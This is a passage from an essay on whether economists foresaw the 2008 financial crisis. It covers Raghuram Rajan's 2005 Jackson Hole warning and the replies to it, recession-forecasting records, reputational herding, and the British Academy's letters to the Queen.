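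Low interest rates strengthen both temptations. An insurance company that has promised fixed payments may be certain to default if it holds safe bonds when rates are low, while riskier investments give it a chance of surviving. Under the contract above, a hedge fund manager who held only safe investments would earn $2.2 million if those investments paid 6 percent, but $1.2 million if they paid 1 percent. A fall in rates after a period of high rates also starts the rise in asset prices.

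Rajan doubted that banks would stay cautious enough to steady other financial firms. Banks could now sell most of a package of mortgages, so they had a reason to make whatever loans investors wanted, including risky "interest-only" ones. They usually kept the slice that takes the first losses, and they replaced the loans they sold with more complicated risks. Rajan cited some data showing that American banks' earnings had become no steadier and that, in several rich countries, a standard measure of how far banks were from default had not improved.

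Rajan's last point was that banks might not always be able to supply cash in a crisis. When Russia defaulted in 1998, frightened investors stopped lending to companies directly and put their money in banks, which lent it to those companies. This worked because everyone thought the banks were safe. In another crisis, the banks might have losses of their own, and nobody would know which ones did. Cash would then go only to the few institutions that were still trusted. If those few also lost confidence in the rest, Rajan wrote, "the inter-bank market could freeze up", and a full financial crisis could follow.

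### How much he claimed

Two years before banks became afraid to lend to one another, Rajan described well how the financial system could amplify a loss, but he said little about what would cause that loss. His symposium speech, *The Greenspan Era* (Rajan 2005), has one sentence on house prices, which he called a source of concern because they were high around the world.

Rajan missed some parts of the crisis and got others wrong. He gave no date and did not single out subprime mortgages. He expected the worst excesses among fund managers and insurers, with banks exposed mainly through the first-loss slices they kept, but banks were also hurt by the senior tranches they had bought, which were supposed to be safe. He also worried a lot about foreign money flowing in and out of poorer countries, which had little to do with how the crisis began.

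His claim was also modest. He said the changes in finance "may also create a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown", but that on balance they had made the world much better off. He described markets as currently "in extremely healthy shape" and said nobody knew the probability of a meltdown well enough to compare the costs of prevention with the benefits. He closed the speech by quoting Greenspan's advice to regulators to "do no harm".

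Rajan's later statements suggest that his paper expressed about as much alarm as he felt. Its caution could also be read as shading towards the consensus, as the theory of forecasting predicts, since he told his audience that the risk had gone up but not by how much. But in the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Raghuram Rajan* (2009), when claiming to have foreseen everything would have flattered him, he said he had thought a crisis possible but "never thought that we'd come to the current pass".

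### Kohn's reply

The organisers had appointed two economists to respond, including Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Kohn had sent Rajan comments on a draft, and a year earlier he had given a speech on how policymakers should handle unlikely disasters. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005) defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", the view that private firms are generally quite good at protecting themselves and that regulators who promise to protect them may only make them careless.

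Kohn began by arguing that if finance lets people choose how much risk to bear, those who like risk will take more of it. That may make the world riskier, but it does not necessarily make the whole financial system more likely to fail. His best evidence that the system was no more fragile came from 2001–03, when share prices fell unusually far and many companies defaulted, yet lenders kept lending and the recession was mild.

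This was reasonable in 2005. The system had survived a real shock, while Rajan was warning of one that had not happened yet. But Rajan had already answered the argument in his paper, saying that a fall in share prices might do less harm than losses on loans, because loan losses fall on banks. Kohn could reply that there had been loan losses too, but nobody had seen a nationwide fall in the value of the houses behind the loans. When it came, lenders did stop lending.

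A long period without a crisis is weak evidence that the risk of one is low. Suppose a sound financial system has a 1 percent chance of a meltdown each year and a dangerous one has a 3 percent chance. The chance of going eighteen years, the length of Greenspan's chairmanship, without a meltdown would be 83 percent in the sound system and 58 percent in the dangerous one. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would still, after those years, see a 41 percent chance that the system was the dangerous one.

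Kohn also pointed out that financial asset prices had not become more volatile over twenty-five years, although an increase in herding might have made them so, and that option prices showed investors expected volatility to stay low. Rajan had looked at much the same figures and drawn the opposite lesson. The economy had become steadier but the stock market had not, so he saw no proof that finance was safer. The option prices were the weaker part of Kohn's case even at the time. If fund managers are eager to sell insurance against disasters, that insurance will be cheap and disasters will look unlikely, so low expected volatility was consistent with both men's theories.

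Kohn also argued that many of those who dealt with fund managers were sophisticated investors with a duty to be careful. Most managers, he said, worked for large institutions that intended to be in business for decades. It was not in these institutions' interest to disguise risks or damage their reputations, so he expected them to design managers' pay accordingly. Rajan already had some evidence against this, such as the supposedly riskless money market funds that nearly lost their investors' money in 1994 through hidden bets on derivatives. Later evidence was much worse for Kohn's argument. In Walker's podcast interview *Raghuram Rajan*, Rajan describes meeting a group of bank risk managers in 2007, shortly before the crisis began, and asking one of them why nobody was discussing the risks. The man replied that anybody who talked about risk "is no longer here". This is one remark, recalled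 years later, but it suggests that some banks had got rid of the people Kohn's argument relied on.

Kohn had a stronger point about Japan. Its banks dominated its financial system, and it had suffered more from financial trouble in the previous fifteen years than any other industrial economy. He thought a central bank could more easily cushion a crisis in markets, by cutting interest rates and supplying cash, than repair a broken banking system. That had been true in 1998 and 2001. But Japan's example was an argument against returning to a system dominated by banks, and Rajan had expressly said in his paper that he did not want that. The crisis of 2008 also did not fit Kohn's division between old banking crises and new market ones. Banks had invested so much in the markets that the two broke down together, and interest rate cuts did much less than before because, as Rajan put it in the Minneapolis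 Fed interview, the banks were in no state to pass them on.

Kohn may have had the better argument about the remedy, though the danger could be real even if the remedy was flawed. Rajan suggested making fund managers keep part of their pay, perhaps a tenth, in the funds they ran until a year after they left. Kohn replied that firms would evade rules on pay, and that such rules have unintended effects. In 1993, for example, Congress changed the tax treatment of executive pay in a way that encouraged companies to pay in stock options, which people later blamed for some of the corporate scandals of the late 1990s. Rajan also admitted that the managers of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, had put plenty of their own money into it.

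Near the end of his reply, Kohn granted that people might well think the economy more stable than it was, and he agreed that reminders of uncertainty were appropriate. The reply reads as candid. He had studied the argument and gave reasons, most of which could be checked. If he was typical of senior officials, the main problem in 2005 was that they sincerely believed the new system was resilient.

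### Summers, Shin and the rest of the room

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was harsher, calling Rajan's premise "slightly Luddite" and "largely misguided", as Wallace recounts. He compared finance with transport. Travellers now depend on aircraft and busy airports, he said, and accidents can be far worse than when people went on foot, but hardly anybody would want to go back.

The comparison is fair about the benefits, which Rajan had also acknowledged. It works less well for the danger, because one plane crash does not usually cause others, while a failing bank can bring down the banks that lent to it. Flying is also safe partly because regulators inspect aircraft closely and ground the suspect ones, so the analogy could equally have supported Rajan's side.

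Hyun Song Shin of the London School of Economics, the second appointed discussant, was more sympathetic to Rajan. He studied the risks that people in a market create by reacting to one another, and he illustrated them with London's Millennium Bridge. When the bridge opened in 2000, it swayed slightly, and the people on it made it sway more by all adjusting their steps at once to keep their balance. An engineer who assumed that pedestrians walk independently would have thought this nearly impossible. A bank makes a similar mistake if it measures its risk on the assumption that other banks will not be selling at the same moment. This answers Kohn's point about diversification, since spreading a risk among many holders doesn't help if they all react to a loss in the same way.

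Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, also supported Rajan on how fund managers are paid. The reception was therefore less one-sided than later retellings suggest. Salon's *Yet another doomsayer gets his day in the sun* (2009) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* article saying that Rajan "came under attack", and The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger the world* (2026) says the elite crowd dismissed him with varying degrees of politeness. *The Greenspan Era* (Kahn 2005), the Kansas City Fed's own summary, written before the crisis, says that participants disagreed about whether markets had become riskier and whether new regulation was desirable. It gives Rajan's argument and Kohn's about equal space. As the host, the bank had reasons to play down a quarrel, but its summary at least shows that the organisers treated Rajan's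 view as one side of a respectable debate.

### Whether the party for Greenspan mattered

The symposium was held to honour Greenspan, and Kahn writes that the participants were "universal in their praise" for him. Rajan later compared his paper to rain on a parade. According to the Credit Writedowns blog post *Who is Raghuram Rajan?*, Paul Krugman was struck by the "obsequiousness toward Alan Greenspan" at the meeting, though he acknowledged that the event was a sort of celebration.

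The occasion surely affected the tone. Kohn presented his whole reply as an account of Greenspan's thinking, and anyone there who agreed with Rajan would have been saying that the guest of honour had let a danger build up. In the earlier example of Ann and Ben, an expert loses more by contradicting someone with a high reputation, and nobody in economics had a higher one than Greenspan. If two experts are each 90 percent likely to be able and they contradict each other, observers should cut both estimates to 47 percent. Rajan also had a good reputation, as a professor at the University of Chicago who had won a major prize for finance researchers under forty. That protected him more than a junior economist would have been protected, but he still had a good deal to lose by disagreeing.

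Greenspan himself, however, warned the same meeting that investors seemed to have grown complacent, that "history has not dealt kindly" with what follows long periods in which they demand little reward for risk, and that the housing boom would "inevitably simmer down". Nobody called him a Luddite for this, so it was evidently acceptable to say that investors were too cheerful. Rajan's critics objected to his further claims that the new financial system gave clever people good reasons to take dangerous risks, and that governments should do something about it.

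Rajan considered the venue the lesser of two reasons for the resistance. In the Minneapolis Fed interview, he said the "bigger issue" was a shared belief that private firms could look after themselves and that the Federal Reserve could clean up if they failed. This seems right, because the National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper as a working paper that autumn, making it available to economists who owed Greenspan no courtesy. If politeness had been the main obstacle, more economists should have accepted the argument after the conference.

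### What the IMF did with the warning

Rajan was in charge of research at the IMF, the obvious place for his warning to gain support, but the institution did not adopt his views. He had marked the paper as his own opinion and not the IMF's, and he opened the speech by saying that these were his "personal views".

Banerji (2010) reviewed the IMF's publications from those years in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, a study for the IMF's internal evaluators. In spring 2006, about eight months after Jackson Hole, the IMF's main report on the world economy, prepared by Rajan's own Research Department, described an "extraordinary purple patch". In spring 2007, after he had left, the report went further and said that risks to the global economy had declined. A separate report on financial stability mentioned some of the relevant dangers, but they were not part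 of the IMF's main public message.

Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, warned of a meltdown in August, yet his department published a cheerful report in April. The way the IMF wrote the report partly explains the discrepancy. Teams working on individual countries supplied their forecasts, and the department combined them, so the result reflected, in Banerji's words, "consensus views across the institution". Rajan could say what he liked in a personal speech, but he could not simply put it in the forecast. The IMF as a whole also assumed that financial innovation was dispersing risk, a view that Kohn held and Rajan had disputed.

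The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) also blamed poor cooperation between departments, the separation of work on finance from work on the wider economy, and a review process that failed to "connect the dots". Rajan was also something of an outsider. He was a finance specialist in a post that had always gone to a leading macroeconomist, and according to Wallace, he remembers colleagues greeting his appointment with "Rajan who?"

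Rajan did expand the IMF's research on the financial sector and try to build it into the IMF's models of national economies, but this proved much harder than anyone had hoped and was still unfinished in 2015. The autumn 2006 report examined how financial systems affect economic cycles. But this research was not an official warning, and governments reading the IMF's headlines would not have known that its chief economist was worried.

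### What Rajan remembers, and what became of him

Rajan knew he was taking a risk. He told Walker that before leaving for Wyoming he had said to his wife, "This speech will either make or break me". If he announced that dangers were building and nothing happened, he would "look really stupid". The herding theory describes this fear, and Rajan's account is useful because he felt it and spoke anyway. But he was recalling it after he had been proved right, and he may have been less nervous at the time than he makes himself sound.

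Rajan went up to Greenspan after the speech and found him "obviously not pleased". Two people from the private sector were also there, telling Greenspan that he had to stop them from taking these risks. Rajan recalls that some of the audience thought he had a point but did not see what anyone could do about it, since many of the risks were already on the books. If he remembers correctly, a few people at Jackson Hole were more worried in conversation than in the official proceedings. This is a small gap between what people said privately and publicly, though he attributes it to resignation rather than fear for their reputations.

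Rajan is otherwise forgiving. He has since been a regulator himself, and he says that about fifteen people are always predicting disaster and one of them will nearly always turn out to be right. Some of his critics later told him that they had missed the danger and should have paid more attention, but others did not. Not everyone in authority dismissed him in 2005. Walker says that Ian Macfarlane, then governor of Australia's central bank, told him that the bank had liked the speech.

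The speech did not end Rajan's career. His IMF contract ended in December 2006 and he went back to Chicago. *Fault Lines*, his book on the causes of the crisis, won a leading prize for business books in 2010, and he was governor of India's central bank from 2013 to 2016. Business Standard's *India envy*, a commentary on that appointment, praised his "remarkable courage" in taking such a stand while holding a top official post, when most others who had foreseen the crisis held no such post. It also noted that Summers was then a favourite to run the Federal Reserve, so being wrong about Rajan's paper had evidently not ruled him out.

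Most of these rewards came after the crisis had proved Rajan right. He had a tenured job to return to in any case, but if the crisis had not come until 2015, people might have remembered him for spoiling Greenspan's farewell. A young economist in 2006, who could not have known how things would turn out, would have seen the IMF's chief economist make a careful argument about a small risk, a former Treasury secretary call it Luddite, and markets keep rising.

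Another economist with doubts may well have decided to keep them to herself. That would be reputational herding, but the episode gives no direct evidence of it, because the people on record are those who spoke. The best explanation of what happened on 27 August 2005 is that Rajan stated his doubts and other experts, most of whom seem to have believed what they were saying, expressed confidence and argued him down. To find out whether anyone else concluded that speaking up was risky, we would need testimony from outside the conference, from people who stayed quiet.

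## Who else warned, and how often such warnings are wrong

Before Rajan, Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned the Jackson Hole symposium in August 2003 that low inflation did not make the financial system safe. In the published version, *Whither monetary and financial stability* (Borio and White 2004), they call an economy more "elastic" the further debt and asset prices can rise before something stops them. Deregulation makes an economy more elastic by giving people more places to borrow. A central bank that raises interest rates only when it sees inflation coming also makes the economy more elastic, because consumer prices can stay stable while debt builds up, as they did in Japan in the 1980s. Borio and White wanted central banks to raise rates occasionally to restrain borrowing, even when they saw no inflation coming.

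Borio and White relied partly on an early-warning indicator that Borio had built with his colleague Philip Lowe. It gives a warning when private credit, as a share of GDP, is 4 percentage points above its trend and share prices are 60 percent above theirs. On data for twenty countries from 1974 to 1999, it picked up 11 of 15 banking crises three to five years ahead and gave false warnings about 1 percent of the time. But Borio and Lowe set the thresholds knowing when the crises had happened, and an indicator based on share prices was poorly suited to a housing boom. Borio and White conceded that property prices matter at least as much. They also saw a danger for indebted households if house prices softened, and knew that markets can freeze under stress, but they did not forecast a crisis.

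### Born and Gramlich

Brooksley Born, a lawyer who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, gave a narrower warning in May 1998. She proposed that her agency ask whether privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) needed more regulation. Greenspan and the Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, publicly opposed her, and Congress soon stopped the agency from acting. Derivatives later helped ruin the insurer AIG, so Born had found a real weakness, but she did not predict what would expose it.

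Edward Gramlich, an economist on the Federal Reserve's board, worried that subprime lenders were cheating poor borrowers. Around 2000 he privately suggested to Greenspan that the Fed's examiners look into lending companies owned by banks. Greenspan opposed this, and Gramlich later told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had not really pursued it. He did discuss subprime lending in speeches and in a 2007 book, but he thought that on balance it had helped people buy homes. Of those who warned, he comes closest to an expert who saw a problem and kept it within his institution, though deference to the chairman explains that at least as well as fear for his reputation.

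### Forecasts of a housing crash

Dean Baker, co-director of the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, called the housing boom a bubble four years before it ended. In *The Run-Up in Home Prices*, Baker (2002) calculated that prices had risen nearly 30 percent more than inflation in seven years, adding $2.6 trillion to housing wealth. He expected builders to stop building and homeowners to spend less once prices fell. In November 2006 he forecast that the American economy would shrink by 0.7 percent in 2007. It grew by about 2 percent, and the recession began that December, as Bezemer (2009) notes in *No One Saw This Coming*, a study of people who predicted the crisis. Baker was right about how a housing crash would cause a recession, but people who sold their houses on his advice in 2002 missed years of rising prices.

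Wynne Godley, a British economist at the Levy Economics Institute in New York State, reasoned from national accounts. Because one person's spending is another's income, the surpluses and deficits of the private sector, the government and foreigners must add up to zero. If the government takes in 2 percent of GDP more than it spends, and foreigners earn 4 percent of GDP more from Americans than they spend on American goods, then American households and firms must be spending 6 percent of GDP more than their income. The United States was in roughly this position in 2000, when Godley and a colleague wrote that its growth depended on households borrowing ever more.

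In April 2007 Godley's group forecast that growth would slow "almost to zero sometime between now and 2008", according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Why some economists could see the crisis coming*. The group expected growth to recover towards 3 percent in 2009–10. Instead, output fell by 2.8 percent in 2009. Godley had foreseen a downturn but not the financial collapse that made it so deep.

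Nouriel Roubini of New York University became the most famous of those who warned of the crisis. In September 2006, Salon (2006) reported that he put the chance of a recession above 70 percent and expected a housing bust to cause it. On 7 September he told an audience at the IMF that he saw "essentially a recession coming by next year", that interest rate cuts would not prevent it, and that other countries would suffer too, according to The Unassuming Economist's *The Return of Dr. Doom*. The recession began in December 2007.

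Later accounts of this speech vary. ABC News' *The Man Who Saw It Coming* credits Roubini with predicting the downfall of subprime lenders and dangers to the banks, the world economy and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Unassuming Economist calls the speech "often misreported". Institutional Economics' *Nouriel Roubini's Secret IMF Speech* reports that the finance writer Eric Falkenstein looked for it on Roubini's website and found a link to something from 2009. Roubini's blog posts from August 2006 are more reliable evidence. In one, he wrote that the troubles of subprime lenders might be the "canary in the mine" for wider distress among housing lenders. This was a forecast that mortgage companies would fail, a smaller event than a panic among the world's largest banks.

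In The Open University's *Prof Nouriel Roubini, Stern School of Business* (2009), Roubini remembers "clear scepticism" when he spoke at the IMF. Prakash Loungani, the IMF economist who had invited him, told ABC News that most of the audience did not share Roubini's view. The IMF still invited him back a year later. In its announcement, *The Risk of a U.S. Hard Landing* (2007), it described its staff as listening carefully to "outside opinions, even contrarian ones". Banks had already become reluctant to lend to one another by the day of that second talk.

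Peter Schiff, a stockbroker, came closest to forecasting the whole disaster. In his book *Crash Proof*, published in early 2007, he predicted a housing crash, the failure of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the collapse of the American financial sector. He also expected the dollar to collapse, but it rose sharply in late 2008.

| Who warned | Main concern | Fall in house prices | Banking collapse |
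| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Born, 1998 | Unregulated derivatives | No | A danger, not a forecast |
| Gramlich, 2000–07 | Abusive subprime loans | No | No |
| Godley, 2000–07 | Households' dependence on debt | Yes | No |
| Baker, 2002–06 | Housing bubble, then recession | Yes | Not part of his recession forecast |
| Borio and White, 2003 | Debt building up behind low inflation | A danger, not a forecast | A danger, not a forecast |
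| Roubini, 2005–07 | Housing bust, then recession | Yes | Partly: mortgage lenders |
| Schiff, 2006–07 | Housing crash and financial collapse | Yes | Yes |

Together, the economists who had given warnings by 2006 predicted a housing slump and a recession. Most of their warnings were vague about the banking panic, which did much of the damage, or left it out. Baker, Godley and Roubini had already shown that they were willing to disagree publicly with most of their colleagues, so if they left the panic out, they probably did not foresee it. This makes it less likely that many quieter economists foresaw the panic and kept it to themselves.

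### Bezemer's twelve

Robert Rubin, who had opposed Born in 1998, said in March 2008 that "few, if any people" had anticipated such a meltdown. Dirk Bezemer, an economist at Groningen University, set out to refute such claims by listing analysts who had predicted the crisis. To qualify, they had to have published the prediction themselves, explained their reasoning, shown how falling house prices would lead to a recession, and given some idea of when.

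Twelve people met Bezemer's criteria: Baker, Godley, Roubini, Schiff, Robert Shiller of Yale, Michael Hudson of the University of Missouri, Steve Keen of the University of Western Sydney, the British writer Fred Harrison, the investor Eric Janszen, the newsletter writer Kurt Richebächer, and Jakob Madsen and his student Jens Sørensen in Copenhagen. Rajan and Borio failed because they gave no date. None of the criteria concerned banks, so Bezemer left out Rajan, who had described how lending between banks could freeze, and included Godley, who had expected a recovery by 2009.

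Bezemer knew that some people would have been right by luck. He argued that lucky guessers would have different reasons, so a shared theory would be a sign of insight. He found that the twelve distinguished between wealth from rising asset prices and wealth from production, watched the debt that accompanied the rising prices, and doubted that incomes could support it. Standard forecasting models left this out. One widely used American model had about 600 variables, but none for household debt. In September 2007 the chairman of the firm that sold it still put the chance of a recession below 50 percent.

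The point about models is the stronger part of Bezemer's case. Even a brave forecaster could not foresee a debt crisis using a model that left out debt. His argument that the analysts shared a theory is weaker, because he included only analysts who had traced a path from house prices to recession, and people who do that are likely to talk about debt and housing wealth. Only three of the twelve had explicit accounting models. Bezemer also did not count how many people had reasoned the same way and predicted crises that never came.

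At least one forecast that Bezemer counted as a success looks doubtful. Keen wrote in December 2006 that Australia would be in recession long before it could reverse the rise in its debt, and might be in one already. In June 2009, Bezemer treated this as correct because official forecasters by then expected Australian output to shrink that year. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers 63 countries, including Australia, and lists every year from 1992 to 2014 in which output fell in any of them. It lists no such year for Australia.

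### What economists published about house prices

A list of people who were right does not show what the rest of the profession thought. In *Reasonable People Did Disagree*, Gerardi, Foote and Willen (2010) reviewed what economists wrote about American house prices during the boom, mainly in 2004–06. They found a few pessimists, some optimists and a majority who would not commit to either view. All three authors worked for the Federal Reserve, which had an interest in the mistake looking reasonable, but they set out the arguments in enough detail for readers to judge.

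The optimists had a serious case. Charles Himmelberg, Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai argued in 2005 that comparing house prices with rents was misleading, because rent should match the yearly cost of owning. That cost includes interest, property tax, maintenance and a margin for risk, minus tax relief and the expected rise in the house's value. If this cost is 6 percent of the price, a house that would rent for $12,000 a year is worth $200,000. If lower interest rates cut the cost to 5 percent, the house is worth $240,000. Interest rates had fallen, and the three found little evidence of a bubble in 46 metropolitan areas. Mayer called people who predicted a collapse "Chicken Littles", according to the Atlanta Fed's *Answering the Bloggers* (2010). But by the same arithmetic, the house is worth $200,000 again if buyers come to expect one percentage point less appreciation a year.

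Economists who would not commit themselves are more relevant to the question of silence, because some had alarming figures. Morris Davis, Andreas Lehnert and Robert Martin found that annual rents had fallen to 3.5 percent of house prices by 2006, the lowest level since their data began in 1960. They wrote that if the figure returned to about 5 percent by 2012, house prices "might fall by 3 percent per year". Prices actually fell about 30 percent in three years. Joshua Gallin found that house prices had usually grown slowly after rents were low relative to prices. He wrote that one might be tempted to call this a bubble, then gave several reasons not to and recommended more research.

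Gerardi and colleagues attribute this caution mainly to economists' training. According to standard theory, if houses were obviously too expensive, investors would bet against them and the price would fall at once, so an economist who claims to have spotted a bubble faces "a heavy burden of proof". Only in a footnote do they mention two other possible reasons, fear for one's reputation and officials' fear of frightening the markets, and they offer no evidence for either. The effects of training and fear for one's reputation are hard to distinguish in published work, because economists would write cautiously whether they believed the theory or doubted it but expected colleagues to enforce it.

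Some pessimists had warned so early that they had lost credibility by the time prices peaked. Paul Krugman argued in 2005 that bubbles form where building is difficult, as on the coasts, but Phoenix and Las Vegas, which had plenty of land, had some of the wildest booms and busts. He later said the evidence "just screamed bubble". Gerardi and colleagues replied that house prices had risen by 60 percent after inflation between 1942 and 1947 and had stayed up. The investors John Paulson and Paolo Pellegrini, who made a fortune betting against subprime mortgages, had simply assumed that prices would return to their old trend. Gerardi and colleagues say this reasoning would have earned "a zero on an undergraduate finance exam".

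Slow publication also contributed. Gallin finished his first draft in 2004, but the paper came out in 2008, with data that ended in 2003. The three authors expected peer-reviewed research to give little warning of the next crash too, and recommended a financial system that could survive a steep fall in prices even without a warning.

### Selection by hindsight

After a disaster, people notice those who predicted it and overlook those who predicted disasters that never happened. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 500 commentators each warn of a crash in one year out of ten, chosen at random. When a crash comes, reporters will find about 50 people who predicted it that year, and about five of them will also have predicted the previous crash. Over a decade with one crash, the group will issue 500 warnings, and about 450 will be false alarms.

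The later records of some economists who did warn of the crisis show the same problem. Keen predicted a fall of about 40 percent in Australian house prices and lost a bet on it. In September 2022 Roubini forecast a long American recession starting by the end of that year, but the economy grew throughout 2023. White still sounded worried more than twenty years after Jackson Hole. The website that carries *Whither monetary and financial stability* (White 2003), a Prague lecture with the same title as the symposium paper, lists posts from February 2026 called "Tremors have started" and "The run on fiat currency".

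These examples mean that being right about 2008 is weak evidence of skill. They do not make the earlier warnings worthless, since a person can be right once for good reasons and wrong later. Vague timing makes skill even harder to judge. Madsen wrote in 2003 that the worst recession since the Second World War was on its way, but Denmark's next recession did not come until 2008. Richebächer said in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future", a prediction that is hard to prove wrong.

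There is also an opposite bias, because any count of false alarms may include some warnings that worked. Borio and White pointed out that a central bank that raises rates to stop a boom can never prove it was right. People see the wealth they lose but not the larger loss the bank prevented.

### How often forecasters miss recessions

A fairer test covers all the forecasts, including those made when nothing happened. An and colleagues, who included the same Loungani who had invited Roubini to the IMF, compared private forecasters' average prediction with the outcome in 1,306 cases, each consisting of one country in one year. They defined a recession as a year in which output fell. The forecasts for April of the year before came out like this:

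| Average forecast | Recession followed | No recession followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output will fall | 5 | 8 |
| Output will grow | 148 | 1,145 |

The forecasters missed 148 of 153 recessions and raised only eight false alarms. When they did predict a recession, one followed 38 percent of the time, about three times the usual rate, so their warnings deserved attention. A forecast of growth gave almost no reassurance, since it lowered the estimated chance of a recession only from 11.7 percent to 11.4. Even in October of the recession year, the average forecast showed growth in 35 of the 153 cases.

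The IMF did no better, missing 147 of the 153 downturns in its own April forecasts. Andrew Brigden, a London economist, later did a count that covered more countries and went back to 1988. He found that the IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of downturns even by the spring of the year they happened, BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports.

An and colleagues' data include seventy recessions before 2008, and the average forecast made the previous April missed every one. Given that record, the failure to forecast the 2008 recession needs little special explanation. In January 2008, after months of trouble in the money markets, economists still expected the American economy to grow by about 3 percent in 2009, but it shrank by about that much.

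However, forecasters who miss a recession may still have seen the danger, because even an honest forecast doesn't show the risk if it gives only a single number for growth. Suppose a forecaster sees a 25 percent chance that output will fall by 3 percent and a 75 percent chance that it will grow by 3 percent. Her average expectation is growth of 1.5 percent. If she publishes only that figure and a recession follows, she counts as having missed it, although she thought a recession was about twice as likely as usual.

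### Whether herding could cause the general failure

But reputational herding may operate before every recession, a possibility An and colleagues mention. If it does, the theory predicts a long record of failure, and 2008 was another instance.

An and colleagues found that forecasters missed booms as well. Even in December of a boom year, the average forecast was still about 1.5 percentage points too low. The researchers take this as some support for the view that forecasters lacked information rather than incentives. The finding counts against a special fear of predicting bad news, but it is weaker evidence against herding, because a forecaster who moves her numbers towards the consensus will understate both booms and recessions.

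The way forecasts change over time is just as ambiguous. When forecasters cut a growth forecast by one percentage point between October and April, they typically cut it by about another third of a point by the following October. If they used all their information at once, one revision would not predict the next. They may be moving slowly to avoid looking foolish. They may also be slow to accept surprises, or some may get the news later than others, which would make the average forecast lag even if each of them were candid.

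Forecasts from simple formulas are more informative, because career concerns don't affect them. Bezemer observes that rules of thumb that extend current trends do well in stable times but fail when conditions change radically. If formulas and people fail at the same moments, concern for reputation cannot fully explain the failures, although people should also know things that formulas leave out.

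Forecasters do predict recessions when the prediction is popular. In October 2022 economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* gave, on average, a 63 percent chance of an American recession within a year, and none came. Herding could explain this, since a false alarm does little harm to a forecaster's reputation when everyone raises it, but so could an honest mistake about the effect of rising interest rates.

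To tell whether forecasters fail to predict recessions out of fear or ignorance, researchers would need each forecaster's published growth forecasts and confidential estimates of the chance of a recession. If herding were the main cause, the confidential estimates would rise well before recessions while the published forecasts stayed close to the consensus. If forecasters did not know a recession was coming, neither would change much beforehand. The Philadelphia Fed's anonymous survey comes close to this test because it asks for the probability that output will fall, but forecasters may reuse their published numbers when they answer.

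## What the British Academy and its critics concluded

Growth forecasts cannot show whether economists missed the danger or hid their worries, so this section looks at how economists themselves explained the failure. The best-known explanation is a letter that two fellows of the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, sent to the Queen on 22 July 2009. Very little of it is about silence. Rival explanations began to appear within a week, and most of them also attribute the failure to something other than fear of speaking up.

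### The letter to the Queen

Tim Besley, an economist at the LSE, and Peter Hennessy, a historian, wrote the letter to summarise a forum that the Academy had held on 17 June. According to Hodgson (2009), in *Letter to the Queen*, Hennessy said that the forum should provide the basis for an "unofficial command paper". (A command paper is a document that the British government presents to Parliament.)

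The 33 listed participants include Nicholas Macpherson, the most senior official at the Treasury, Paul Tucker of the Bank of England, and Thomas Huertas of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated British banks. Besley was on the Bank's interest rate committee at the time. The Treasury, the Bank and the FSA had shared the job of spotting financial risks before the crisis, so some of the people explaining the failure worked for the institutions that had failed. The list includes none of Bezemer's twelve successful forecasters, nor Rajan, Borio or White.

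Besley and Hennessy conceded early on that "Many people did foresee the crisis", and mentioned repeated warnings from the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England. But they wrote that nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing or ferocity. This is consistent with the record of individual warnings, most of which did not mention the banking panic.

Their main explanation is that each person was watching only part of the system. One large British bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, but they mostly worked on particular loans or securities. The Bank of England kept inflation low, as its mandate required. "Everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly on its own merit", they wrote, but no single authority was responsible for how the risks fitted together.

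Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose ten banks each have a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that at least five fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If they all hold the same securities and would fail together, that chance is 2 percent. A supervisor who looks at only one bank sees a 2 percent risk in both cases.

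Besley and Hennessy also thought that people had little wish to look harder. Households had cheap credit, bankers had bonuses and the government had plenty of tax revenue, all of which encouraged "a psychology of denial", which is close to groupthink.

The British Academy's letter mentions herding once, near the end, where it lists "the psychology of herding and the mantra of financial and policy gurus" among the causes of the crisis. It does not say who was herding, and the phrase could easily refer to investors who followed one another into mortgage securities. The letter never mentions an expert who had doubts and withheld them. It concludes that the crisis was "principally a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people", and people who could not imagine the crisis would have had no warning to withhold.

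### A warning system that nobody would run

The Academy held a second forum in December 2009 on how to avoid a repeat, and Besley and Hennessy wrote to the Queen again on 8 February 2010. Their letter, the Academy's *Financial and Economic Horizon-Scanning*, recommends looking out for possible shocks and working out their effects, without trying to forecast when they will happen.

Parts of the British government had already done some of this. In 2003, analysts at the Ministry of Defence warned that economic shocks were likely to become more damaging as countries became more interdependent. In 2006, the government's Horizon-Scanning Centre said regulators were struggling to keep up with securitization and derivatives. Officials rehearsed a bank failure in 2005 but did not prioritize the legislation they would have needed, and it never appeared. No institution was responsible for combining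 this work. Ministers were hard to interest because some found the exercise too gloomy and others thought the dangers too remote.

The second letter does describe one kind of silence. The Bank of England produced a monthly World Risk Briefing that it kept inside the building. Officials feared that a leak would cause the events they worried about, such as a run on a bank or on the currency. This is a private–public gap, but it need not involve anyone's reputation as an expert.

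The forum was reluctant to endorse a regular summary of risks from across government, and nobody volunteered to lead the work. Besley and Hennessy ended by suggesting that the Queen ask for a monthly summary herself, since officials could hardly refuse her. The episode gives some support to their first letter, because even after the crisis, when everyone agreed that somebody should watch the whole system, no institution wanted to do it.

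### Training and models

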